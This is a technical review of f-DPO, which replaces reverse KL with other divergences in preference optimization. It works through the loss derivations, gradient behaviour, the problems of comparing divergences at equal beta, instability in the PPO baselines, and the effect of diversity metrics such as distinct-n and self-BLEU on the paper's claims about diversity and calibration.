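# Measured diversity and calibration effects of non-KL divergence constraints in preference optimization

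## Preference optimization and the divergences compared

Preference optimization trains a language model on human comparisons. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the marked one more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. This penalty is a divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and most methods use the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that reverse KL makes a model's answers too similar, and that the choice of divergence also affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPO, a training method based on this argument, and much of the later discussion builds on that paper.

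### From comparisons to a trained model

The training data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To learn from them one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a score, the reward $r$, and makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

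$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, people are equally likely to prefer either one. They prefer a response whose reward is one point higher about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is two points higher about 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

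The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then fit a second network, the reward model, so that its scores make the recorded human choices as likely as possible. Finally they train the language model by reinforcement learning, which samples responses and raises the probability of those that score well. The quantity to maximize is

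$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after the first stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller value lets the model move further from the reference to increase reward.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without the penalty, the best policy gives all the probability to the single response with the highest reward, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say the penalty keeps the model producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and also preserves variety. Reverse KL was therefore adopted partly to protect diversity, and critics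 argue that it does this badly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can do. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward. Writing $u(y) = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability ratio, this gives $r = \beta \log u + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model looks only at differences, so it drops out. What remains is an ordinary supervised loss:

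$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log u(y_w) - \beta \log u(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Training on the DPO loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with most weight on the pairs the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

With a smaller $\beta$, the model has to move much further from the reference model to fit the same human judgment. If people prefer the chosen response 73% of the time, the reward gap is one point. At $\beta = 1$, the model fits that pair once the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of 2.7 over the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor has to be about 22,000. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a response is a product over perhaps a hundred words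 or word fragments.

### The family of f-divergences

Reverse KL belongs to a large family. Take any convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and average it over the reference model's outputs:

$$D_f(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(u(y))\big].$$

If the trained model equals the reference, $u$ is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Convexity ensures that it never falls below zero, and if $f$ is strictly convex around 1, any departure costs something. Each choice of $f$ puts its own price on raising or lowering the probability of a response. Four of them appear in the comparison that Wang and colleagues made:

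| Divergence | $f(u)$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $u\log u$ | the average of $\log u$ over the trained model's outputs |
| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | the average of $-\log u$ over the reference model's outputs |
| Jensen–Shannon (JS) | $u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$ | how far both models lie from their average |
| Alpha, $0<\alpha<1$ | $\dfrac{u^{1-\alpha}-(1-\alpha)u-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$ | a range between the two KLs |

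In this convention, the alpha divergence approaches reverse KL as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and forward KL as $\alpha$ goes to 1. Other papers use different conventions for $\alpha$.

The JS function in the table is twice the textbook JS divergence, so the same $\beta$ gives twice the penalty. The textbook version mixes the two distributions equally, takes the KL divergence of each from the mixture, and averages the two values. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. The table's function adds the two KL values instead of averaging them. This affects any comparison of JS with another divergence "at the same $\beta$".

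### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and the reference model assigns 49% probability to each and 2% to nonsense. Suppose also that the model being trained cannot match this distribution exactly and can only be narrow or broad. The narrow model keeps A and nearly drops B, while the broad model keeps both but gives substantial probability to nonsense.

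| | Reference | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Answer B | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Nonsense | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Reverse KL from reference | | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Forward KL from reference | | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| JS (textbook) from reference | | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Alpha ($\alpha=0.5$) from reference | | 0.89 | 0.57 |

The narrow model is closer to the reference under reverse KL, and the broad model is closer under forward KL, because the two divergences average over different outputs. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's own outputs, so an answer the model almost never gives has little effect on the sum. The narrow model's loss of B therefore contributes almost nothing, while the broad model's nonsense, which is twenty times as probable as under the reference, contributes 1.2. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, where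 B appears half the time, so the near-disappearance of B alone adds 1.9 for the narrow model. If the narrow model never produced B, forward KL would be infinite and reverse KL would stay at about 0.7.

Researchers call the first behavior mode-seeking, because it tends to settle on one peak of the distribution, and the second mass-covering. JS and the alpha divergence at 0.5 give the same result as forward KL in this example, though by smaller margins.

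Training combines this penalty with a reward for good answers. If A and B have a reward of 1 and nonsense has a reward of 0, the narrow model's expected reward is 0.99 and the broad model's is 0.60. Under reverse KL, the narrow model scores higher overall at every $\beta$. The broad model scores higher under forward KL only if $\beta$ is above about 0.34, and under textbook JS only if it is above about 6. Training with a mass-covering penalty can therefore still produce a narrow model if the coefficient is small.

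The example also assumed a model that cannot reach the best solution. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) make this condition explicit in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. When a model is trained toward a fixed target distribution, the choice of divergence affects the final optimum only if the model family does not contain the target. Otherwise, the optimum is the target itself for every divergence. RLHF with a reverse KL penalty is this kind of training, with the exact solution above as its target. That solution multiplies the probabilities of two equally good answers by the same factor, whatever $\beta$ is, so it does not drop either one.

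A small $\beta$ magnifies small differences in reward. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and earn rewards of 1 and 0.8, the exact solution splits them 55 to 45 at $\beta = 1$ and 88 to 12 at $\beta = 0.1$. For rewards of 0 or 1, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that as $\beta$ shrinks, any advantage in the share of valid outputs outweighs closeness to the base model. If the model family cannot reach the ideal target, the paper predicts that optimization moves toward collapsed policies instead.

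In f-DPO, unlike in the setting Go and colleagues describe, changing the divergence moves the optimum even for a perfectly flexible model, because the divergence penalizes distance from the reference model while the reward pulls away from it. With the same rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a forward KL penalty gives a split of about 81 to 19, more even than reverse KL's 88 to 12. But reverse KL with $\beta$ raised to 0.14 gives almost the same split. Any claim that a new divergence adds variety therefore has to account for the possibility that a stronger reverse KL penalty may do the same.

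### Why reverse KL came under suspicion

By mid-2023, several groups had reported that preference-trained models gave narrower outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites four papers, from 2021 to 2023, for the finding that reinforcement learning reduced the diversity of a model's samples, known as mode collapse. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers came close to the most common view among liberals and moderates, with 99% approval of Joe Biden, although real liberals and moderates disagree among themselves.

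A narrower distribution of answers is not always worse. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a good model should know about but should not assert in half of its answers on the topic.

The calibration worry rests largely on OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took four-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and compared the probability the model gave each option with how often that option was correct. The two matched well for the pretrained model and much less well after post-training. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already described a quick experiment in which models trained by RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. A single adjustment of the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities, largely fixed this on several tasks, but the paper warns that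 more intensive training might do damage that temperature cannot undo. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) still describes calibration as fair after pretraining and at risk from reinforcement learning, and adds a second risk from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

None of these reports isolates reverse KL as the cause. OpenAI compared a model before and after its whole post-training process, and Santurkar and colleagues compared commercial models whose training details were not public. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes mode collapse partly to the switch from a supervised objective to a reinforcement learning one, citing Song and colleagues (2023). Wang and colleagues cite the same work but specify a switch to reinforcement learning *with reverse KL*. Only Wang and colleagues' version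 suggests that a different divergence would help.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) lists many studies in which RLHF reduced diversity despite the KL penalty, and notes that collapse depends on $\beta$. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two model lineages through the same three training stages and finds that they lose diversity at different stages, in line with the makeup of their training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models are too uniform on some datasets and too varied on others, and that supervised fine-tuning moves them toward the right level in both cases. Some of the loss of diversity may therefore already be present in the reference model, and a penalty that keeps a model near its reference cannot remove it.

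### The two claims

Wang and colleagues at the University of Chicago released their paper in September 2023 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. Their method keeps DPO's supervised loss but replaces $\log u$ with a different function of $u$ for each divergence. The abstract contains both the diversity claim and the calibration claim.

The first claim is that divergences other than reverse KL raise diversity. On this account, reverse KL gives the best alignment with human preferences but the least varied text, and developers can give up some alignment for more diversity by choosing JS, forward KL or an alpha divergence. Go and colleagues had made a related claim for JS seven months earlier, using an algorithm that learns from the model's own samples and needs an explicit target distribution.

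The second claim is that divergence constraints "directly influence" expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. This could mean that a model that stays closer to a well-calibrated reference stays better calibrated, whichever divergence is used. It could also mean that the type of divergence matters, so that JS, for example, would give better calibration than reverse KL. Evidence for the first reading would not establish the second.

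Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeat the diversity claim in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. They state without qualification that the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL reduces output diversity, and they present f-DPO as a way to a better trade-off. Their passage on f-DPO gives no measurements and does not mention calibration. The claim traces back to the experiments in the 2023 paper.

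## How each divergence changes the training loss

DPO inverts the exact solution of the RLHF objective to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Wang and colleagues do the same for other f-divergences. The loss keeps its form, except that a different function of the probability ratio $u$ replaces $\log u$.

### Deriving the f-DPO loss

The objective is the one from RLHF with a general divergence as the penalty:

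$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_f(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The solution must be a probability distribution, so its values must sum to one and none may be negative. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a number to each of these constraints: $\lambda$ for the sum, and $\mu(y)\ge 0$ for the non-negativity of each response's probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero and solving for the reward gives

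$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(u(y)) + \lambda - \mu(y).$$

Here $f'$ is the derivative of $f$, the rate at which the penalty grows as the ratio rises. Since $\lambda$ is the same for every response to a prompt, only $\mu(y)$ causes difficulty. It must be zero for any response the optimal model gives with positive probability, but it can be nonzero for a response the model never gives.

If $f'$ has no finite value at $u=0$, as with the logarithm, the optimal model never gives a response zero probability at any finite reward, so every $\mu(y)$ is zero. For total variation and chi-squared, $f'$ is finite at $u=0$, so the optimal model can give a response zero probability, and that response's ratio $u$ then no longer determines its reward.

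Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each and $\beta = 0.1$. Under chi-squared, where $f(u)=(u-1)^2$, the exact optimum assigns the worse response zero probability once the reward gap reaches 0.4. A gap of 4 produces the same model as a gap of 0.4, so the gap can't be recovered from the model.

The theorem also requires that the reference model give every response some probability, as ordinary language models do, and that $f'$ be invertible, so that each reward corresponds to one ratio. Total variation fails the invertibility condition too, because its derivative takes only two values.

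For the four divergences in the comparison, the reward is therefore $\beta f'(u)$ plus a constant. The constant cancels within a pair, as it does in DPO, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u(y_w)) - \beta f'(u(y_l))\big)\Big].$$

To compute the loss, one scores both responses with the model and the frozen reference model, applies $f'$ to each model-to-reference probability ratio, passes the scaled difference through the logistic function, and takes the negative log. For reverse KL, $f'(u)=\log u+1$, and the ones cancel in the difference, leaving the DPO loss.

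Wang and colleagues also give a first attempt at the general solution, with the normalizer $Z(x)$ multiplying the ratio inside $f'$. That factor cancels for reverse KL, but for the other divergences it would remain, and one would have to estimate it from many samples. This formula can't be right in general, because adding the same constant to every reward changes the model it gives but not the true optimum. The normalization belongs in the added term $\lambda$, where the theorem puts it.

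The derivation describes the optimal model, but the loss applies it to a model still in training. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object in *f-PO* that the link between reward and probability ratio holds only at the optimum, so the approximation is poor early in training. Their objection applies to DPO as well as f-DPO. One can answer that the loss fits the Bradley–Terry model to the data, with the reward written in terms of the ratio, and that a flexible enough model reaches the right solution when the fit is perfect. This doesn't answer the objection for real models, which don't fit the data perfectly.

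In f-PO, Han and colleagues keep $\beta \log u$ as the reward for every divergence, turn the reward gap into a predicted preference probability, and use $f$ to compare that probability with the human label. Here $f$ changes the scoring outside the logistic function, whereas in f-DPO it changes the reward inside it. They also call $-\log u$, the function that f-DPO uses for forward KL, "reverse KL", because they measure distance from the optimal model and order the two distributions differently. A gain reported for a divergence in f-PO is therefore not evidence about the f-DPO loss of the same name.

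### The pull on chosen and rejected responses

Training changes log-probabilities, so the table gives the slope of the reward with respect to $\log u$ for each divergence. It also gives the most reward that a response can gain by becoming more probable than it is under the reference model.

| Divergence | $f'(u)$ | Slope of reward in $\log u$ | Largest gain above $u=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\log u + 1$ | $\beta$ | no limit |
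| JS | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | $\beta/(1+u)$ | $\beta\log 2$ |
| Alpha, $0<\alpha<1$ | $(1-u^{-\alpha})/\alpha$ | $\beta u^{-\alpha}$ | $\beta/\alpha$ |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | $\beta/u$ | $\beta$ |

For a pair with reward gap $\Delta$, each gradient descent step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response, each in proportion to $(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ times that response's slope. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability the model still assigns to the wrong order, and it shrinks as the model fits the pair.

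At the start of training every ratio is 1, so reverse KL, forward KL and the alpha divergences all have slope $\beta$, and their losses produce gradients of the same size. JS has slope $\beta/2$, so its initial gradients are half as large. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales gradients, removes much of this initial difference in speed, but not the difference in how far the model must eventually move.

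The losses differ more as the model moves away from the reference. When $\beta=0.1$ and a chosen response has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference, the slope of its term in the preference margin with respect to its log probability is still 0.1 under reverse KL. The slope is 0.032 under the alpha divergence at 0.5, 0.010 under forward KL and 0.009 under JS. Each further doubling of the response's probability therefore adds as much to the margin as the first did under reverse KL. The other three losses give little incentive to raise the probability further.

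The order of the slopes changes for a rejected response that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability. The slope is 0.1 under reverse KL and 0.091 under JS, but 0.32 under alpha 0.5 and 1.0 under forward KL. So JS behaves like reverse KL for responses that lose probability and like forward KL for responses that gain it.

The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ limits how far forward KL lowers rejected responses despite its steep slope below 1, as expected of a divergence that penalizes dropping them. Suppose the chosen response stays at $u=1$ and the rejected one falls. When the rejected response reaches a tenth of its reference probability, the forward KL loss pushes it down between six and seven times as hard as the reverse KL loss. At a hundredth, the implied reward gap under forward KL is 9.9 and the push has almost vanished, while reverse KL still pushes nearly 80 times as hard as forward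 KL.

### A worked example

With $\beta=0.1$, a chosen response with $u=2$ and a rejected response with $u=0.5$, the reward gap is $0.1\times(\log 2-\log 0.5)=0.139$ under reverse KL and $0.1\times(-0.5+2)=0.150$ under forward KL. The table gives the same calculation for a pair that has moved much further and for one in which both responses have lost probability.

| Reward gap at $\beta=0.1$ | $u=2$ and $0.5$ | $u=10$ and $0.1$ | $u=0.5$ and $0.05$ |
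|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.139 | 0.461 | 0.230 |
| JS | 0.069 | 0.230 | 0.195 |
| Alpha ($\alpha=0.5$) | 0.141 | 0.569 | 0.612 |
| Forward KL | 0.150 | 0.990 | 1.800 |

For the small change in the first column, all four divergences imply that people would prefer the chosen response between 52% and 54% of the time, and all except JS give nearly the same figure. In the second column, forward KL implies 73%, reverse KL 61% and JS 56%, even though the model's probabilities are the same in every row.

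The divergences also differ in how much each response contributes to the gap in the second column. Under reverse KL, the chosen response's rise and the rejected response's fall contribute 0.23 each. Under forward KL, the rise contributes 0.09 and the fall 0.90. At this $\beta$, a rise can contribute at most 0.1 under forward KL and 0.069 under JS, so a model trained with either must represent any strong preference mainly by lowering the rejected response's probability.

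The third column may be closest to real training. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a manual page for the widely used TRL library, says that DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected responses rather than raising chosen ones. In that case, most of the movement takes place below $u=1$, where forward KL and the alpha divergences differ most from reverse KL and JS differs least.

### Why equal beta is not a fair comparison

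Changing $f$ while holding $\beta$ fixed also changes the strength of the constraint, as the worked example shows, so it doesn't give a fair comparison of divergences. If one divergence gives a larger reward gap at the same ratios, the model can fit the same human judgment while staying closer to the reference model, so the constraint is stronger.

The divergences require very different changes in probability to fit the same preference. Suppose the model fits a 73% preference, a reward gap of one point, by multiplying the chosen response's probability by some factor and dividing the rejected response's by the same factor. At $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 10 under forward KL, 27 under alpha 0.5, 148 under reverse KL and 22,000 under JS.

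No fixed conversion rate between betas would correct for this. To match the gaps that reverse KL produces at $\beta=0.1$ in the three columns above, forward KL would need $\beta$ values of 0.092, 0.047, and 0.013, and JS would need 0.2, 0.2, and 0.12. The right rate depends on how far the model has moved and which of the two responses moved, and both change during training.

If models trained with forward KL and reverse KL at the same $\beta$ differ in diversity, the cause may be the strength of the constraint rather than the shape of the divergence. To separate the two, an experimenter has to train with several values of $\beta$ for each divergence and compare models that reach the same reward.

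Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage of f-DPO that it adds no hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. The formula adds none except $\alpha$, which the alpha divergence requires. In practice, a developer who changes the divergence also has to choose $\beta$ again.

For all four divergences, $f'$ increases with $u$, so the chosen response has the higher implied reward exactly when it has the higher ratio. Preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model orders correctly, therefore doesn't depend on which $f'$ is used to score a given trained model. The choice of $f'$ does affect the loss value, the average reward gap and the probability the model assigns to a preference.

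### The two reinforcement learning baselines

For each divergence, Wang and colleagues compared f-DPO with two versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The conventional version, "PPO (reward)", subtracts the divergence penalty from the reward of each sampled response and maximizes the result. "PPO (loss)" uses PPO to maximize the plain reward and ordinary gradient descent to reduce the divergence as a separate term.

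The second version exists because the first became unstable with forward KL and JS. PPO trains a value function to predict the reward that a partly written response will end up earning, and it reinforces choices that turn out better than predicted. If the reward includes the penalty, the value function has to predict the penalty as well.

An f-divergence averages over the reference model's outputs, but PPO samples from the model in training. Each sample's penalty must therefore be $f(u)/u$. With $t=1/u$, the number of times more probable a response is under the reference model, the penalties are

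$$-\log t\ \ \text{(reverse KL)},\qquad t\log t-(t+1)\log\tfrac{t+1}{2}\ \ \text{(JS)},\qquad t\log t\ \ \text{(forward KL)}.$$

If the model produces a response that is 20 times as probable under the reference model as under the model itself, reverse KL gives it a small bonus of 3.0, JS a penalty of 10.5 and forward KL a penalty of 59.9. At 1,000 times as probable, the reverse KL bonus is 6.9, while the penalties are about 690 for JS and 6,900 for forward KL. Such samples are rare, which makes the problem worse because the value function trains mostly on moderate numbers and occasionally on an enormous one.

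Wang's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models with Human Preferences*, which includes the f-DPO work, plots the divergence per token (a word or word fragment) during PPO training on film reviews. The axis ends at about 0.4 for reverse KL, about 15,000 for forward KL and about 30,000 for JS. The JS penalty is smaller than the forward KL penalty at equal $t$, so its longer axis suggests that the size of the rare extremes varies a good deal from run to run. Average rewards in the same experiments were between about 0.5 and 1, while a divergence of 15,000 becomes a penalty of 150 even at 0.01, the smallest coefficient that Wang and colleagues tried.

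The second version removes the penalty from the value function's target, and it did better than the first on the trade-off between reward and divergence for JS, forward KL and the alpha divergences. To estimate the divergence from samples, Wang and colleagues used

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\rho)-f'(1)(\rho-1)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of the two distributions and the samples come from the one in the denominator. The subtracted term averages to zero, so it leaves the expected value alone. It reduces the noise, because a convex function never lies below its tangent line and so no single sample can contribute a negative amount.

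Two of the printed formulas don't match these definitions. The main text gives the first baseline's penalty as $f(u)$, without the division by $u$, although the appendix has the correct forms. The formula for the second baseline lists the two models in the opposite order from the definition, which would swap forward and reverse KL if read literally. Both may be slips of notation, but anyone who reproduces the baselines will have to decide which version to implement.

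The two baselines were also tuned differently from f-DPO. For the film reviews, Wang and colleagues ran each PPO variant with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, but fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for f-DPO. The PPO runs therefore test each divergence at several constraint strengths, while the f-DPO runs compare the divergences at the same $\beta$.

### Extreme ratios in f-DPO

The f-DPO loss for forward KL contains $1/u$, the same quantity that caused problems in PPO. The logistic function partly prevents them, because when a rejected response becomes extremely improbable, the reward gap becomes very large, the loss goes to zero and the pair stops affecting training.

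The chosen response has no similar protection. If the model gives each token of a 100-token chosen response a probability 10% lower than the reference model does, the whole response becomes about 38,000 times less probable. If the rejected response has stayed at $u=1$, the loss on this pair at $\beta=0.1$ is about 1.4 under reverse KL and about 3,800 under forward KL. The forward KL gradient strongly pushes the chosen response's probability back up, as forward KL is meant to do, but a single pair like this can dominate a training step.

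Hugging Face's trainer uses reverse KL by default and offers forward KL, JS and alpha divergences as options, with $\alpha$ defaulting to 0.5. It allows the alternatives only with losses that depend on the difference between the chosen and rejected rewards. It also clips the gradient norm to 1.0 by default, which keeps one extreme pair from moving the model too far in a single step but doesn't keep that pair from setting the step's direction.

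The manual lists no setting that caps the ratio itself, and it doesn't explain what happens when a ratio is too large for the computer to represent. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, $1/u$ overflows once $\log u$ falls below about −89. For a response of 1,000 tokens, close to the trainer's default limit of 1,024 for a whole sequence, $u$ has to drop by an average of only about 8.5% per token to reach that point. Reverse KL and JS avoid the problem because both can be computed directly from $\log u$. An implementation of forward KL has to cap the exponent or risk infinite or undefined losses.

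The trainer also defaults to $\beta = 0.1$ for every divergence. A user who changes only the divergence option is therefore running the equal-$\beta$ comparison without knowing the relative strength of the constraints.

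## How output diversity is measured

To compare how varied the answers are under different divergences, Wang and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each test prompt and reported four metrics: predictive entropy, self-BLEU, distinct-1 and distinct-2. Predictive entropy depends on the model's probabilities, while the other three depend only on the sampled words.

### Definitions

Predictive entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs and zero when it always gives the same one:

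$$H(x) = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log \pi(y\mid x).$$

If four outputs are equally likely, the entropy is $\log 4$, which is 1.39 nats (natural logarithm) or 2 bits (base-2 logarithm). If one output has 97% of the probability and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 nats.

Researchers can estimate the entropy of a model's responses by averaging $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over sampled responses, since they can't sum over every possible response. They can also average the entropy of the next-token distribution over the positions in a text. The two methods give very different numbers, since a model with 1 nat of entropy at each token has an entropy of about 100 nats over a 100-token response.

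Distinct-n pools a set of responses and counts their n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

Self-BLEU borrows BLEU, a machine-translation score for the overlap between a text and one or more reference texts. It scores each of the $K$ responses with the other responses as references, then averages:

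$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\{y_j\}_{j\neq i}\big), \qquad \text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1p_2\cdots p_N)^{1/N}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in a reference, and $b$ is a penalty for responses shorter than the references. $N$ is usually 4. High self-BLEU means the responses repeat each other's wording.

### Three responses scored by hand

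Suppose a model answers "How can I relax after work?" three times, with "Go for a walk", "Go for a run" and "Read a good book". The answers contain twelve words, of which eight are different, so distinct-1 is 8/12, or 0.67. They contain nine two-word sequences, of which seven are different, so distinct-2 is 7/9, or 0.78.

This self-BLEU example uses $N=2$ to keep the sums short. "Go for a walk" shares three of its four words and two of its three word pairs with the other responses, so it scores $\sqrt{3/4\times 2/3}=0.71$. "Go for a run" gets the same score. "Read a good book" shares only the word "a" and no pairs, so it scores zero. The average of the three scores is 0.47.

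Other common settings give different results for the same three responses. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses all the other responses as references at once, as above. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) instead averages over pairs of responses, which would give 0.24 here. With $N=4$, no four-word sequence occurs twice, so every response scores zero unless the software adds a small amount to empty counts (smoothing).

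The table shows what happens when the set changes.

| Set of responses | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU ($N=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, run, book | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| "Take an evening stroll" replaces the book | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| "Blorp dask vint quem" replaces the book | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| "Go for a swim" joins the original three | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

When the stroll answer replaces the book answer, two of the three answers give the same advice, yet distinct-1 rises and the other two scores don't change. An answer of four made-up words scores equally well. Adding the swim answer introduces a fourth idea, but all three scores then indicate less variety.

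### Which kind of diversity

Output diversity can be measured across prompts or among answers to the same prompt. A model that gives each prompt a different answer, but repeats that answer every time it is sampled, is diverse only across prompts. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which alignment reduced diversity relative to supervised fine-tuning, more among answers to the same prompt than across prompts.

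Self-BLEU measures similarity among answers to one prompt if the experimenter computes it separately for each prompt. Distinct-n measures diversity across whichever responses the experimenter pools, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they pooled responses to one prompt or to many. At a temperature of 0.6, their reverse KL model has a distinct-1 of 0.0092. If they pooled 25 responses of similar length to one prompt, each response's own distinct-1 could be at most 0.23, so each word in it would appear more than four times on average. Either the responses were very long or repetitive, or the count covers several prompts and mixes diversity within a prompt with diversity across prompts.

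Repetition within a single response also lowers distinct-n, even when the responses differ from each other. For example, one JS-trained response that Wang and colleagues print repeats the same sentence about ribosomes three times.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) divides diversity into form (vocabulary and sentence patterns) and content (meaning). Distinct-n and self-BLEU measure form, so a model that defended the same political opinion in 25 different wordings would score well on both, even though its opinions would be as uniform as the survey answers that Santurkar and colleagues collected from text-davinci-003. Predictive entropy mixes form and content because it treats two paraphrases as separate outputs, just as it does two opposing opinions.

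### What else moves the scores

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) describes distinct-n's division by the total n-gram count as a safeguard against longer texts looking more varied. In practice the division overcorrects, because common words recur and the ratio falls when responses are longer or when there are more of them.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* also uses expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), which divides the number of different n-grams in a set by the number expected if the same total were drawn uniformly at random. The correction is small for sets of ordinary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 2,500 random draws give about 2,440 different tokens, so the adjustment raises distinct-1 by 2.5% and leaves distinct-2 almost unchanged.

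Comparing equal amounts of text is safer. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* compares human writing with sets of model outputs of the same size, averages the results over 20 draws, and states its n-gram length, smoothing method and tokenizer.

Cleaning a model's outputs can affect measured diversity as much as how they are sampled. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) removes empty and duplicate outputs before scoring each dialogue context, so a model that gave one answer 24 times and another once would be scored on only two responses.

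Measured diversity depends on the sampling temperature and the nucleus cut-off. Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to a chosen value, top-p. Lowering top-p removes unlikely tokens, and lowering the temperature makes them rarer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, raising the reverse KL model's temperature from 0.6 to 1.4 multiplied distinct-2 by about eleven, while switching from reverse to forward KL at a temperature of 1 raised it by about 40%.

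Sampling settings can reverse a comparison of diversity. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compares a model with its ninth generation of retraining on its own outputs. At each of three top-p values, the later generation had higher distinct-n than the original at some temperatures and lower distinct-n at others. At a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, self-BLEU did not change in a consistent direction across five random seeds when the text was split at line breaks, but it fell in all five when the text was split into 50-token windows.

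An unstated setting may also explain why two diversity scores in the f-DPO results appear inconsistent. At a temperature of 1.4, Wang and colleagues report a distinct-2 of 0.66 and a self-BLEU of 0.80 for reverse KL. If 66% of the word pairs are distinct, at least 31% occur only once and can't match anything in another response, which limits self-BLEU with $N=4$ to about 0.75. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have computed the two scores with different text units, n-gram lengths or smoothing, none of which the paper specifies.

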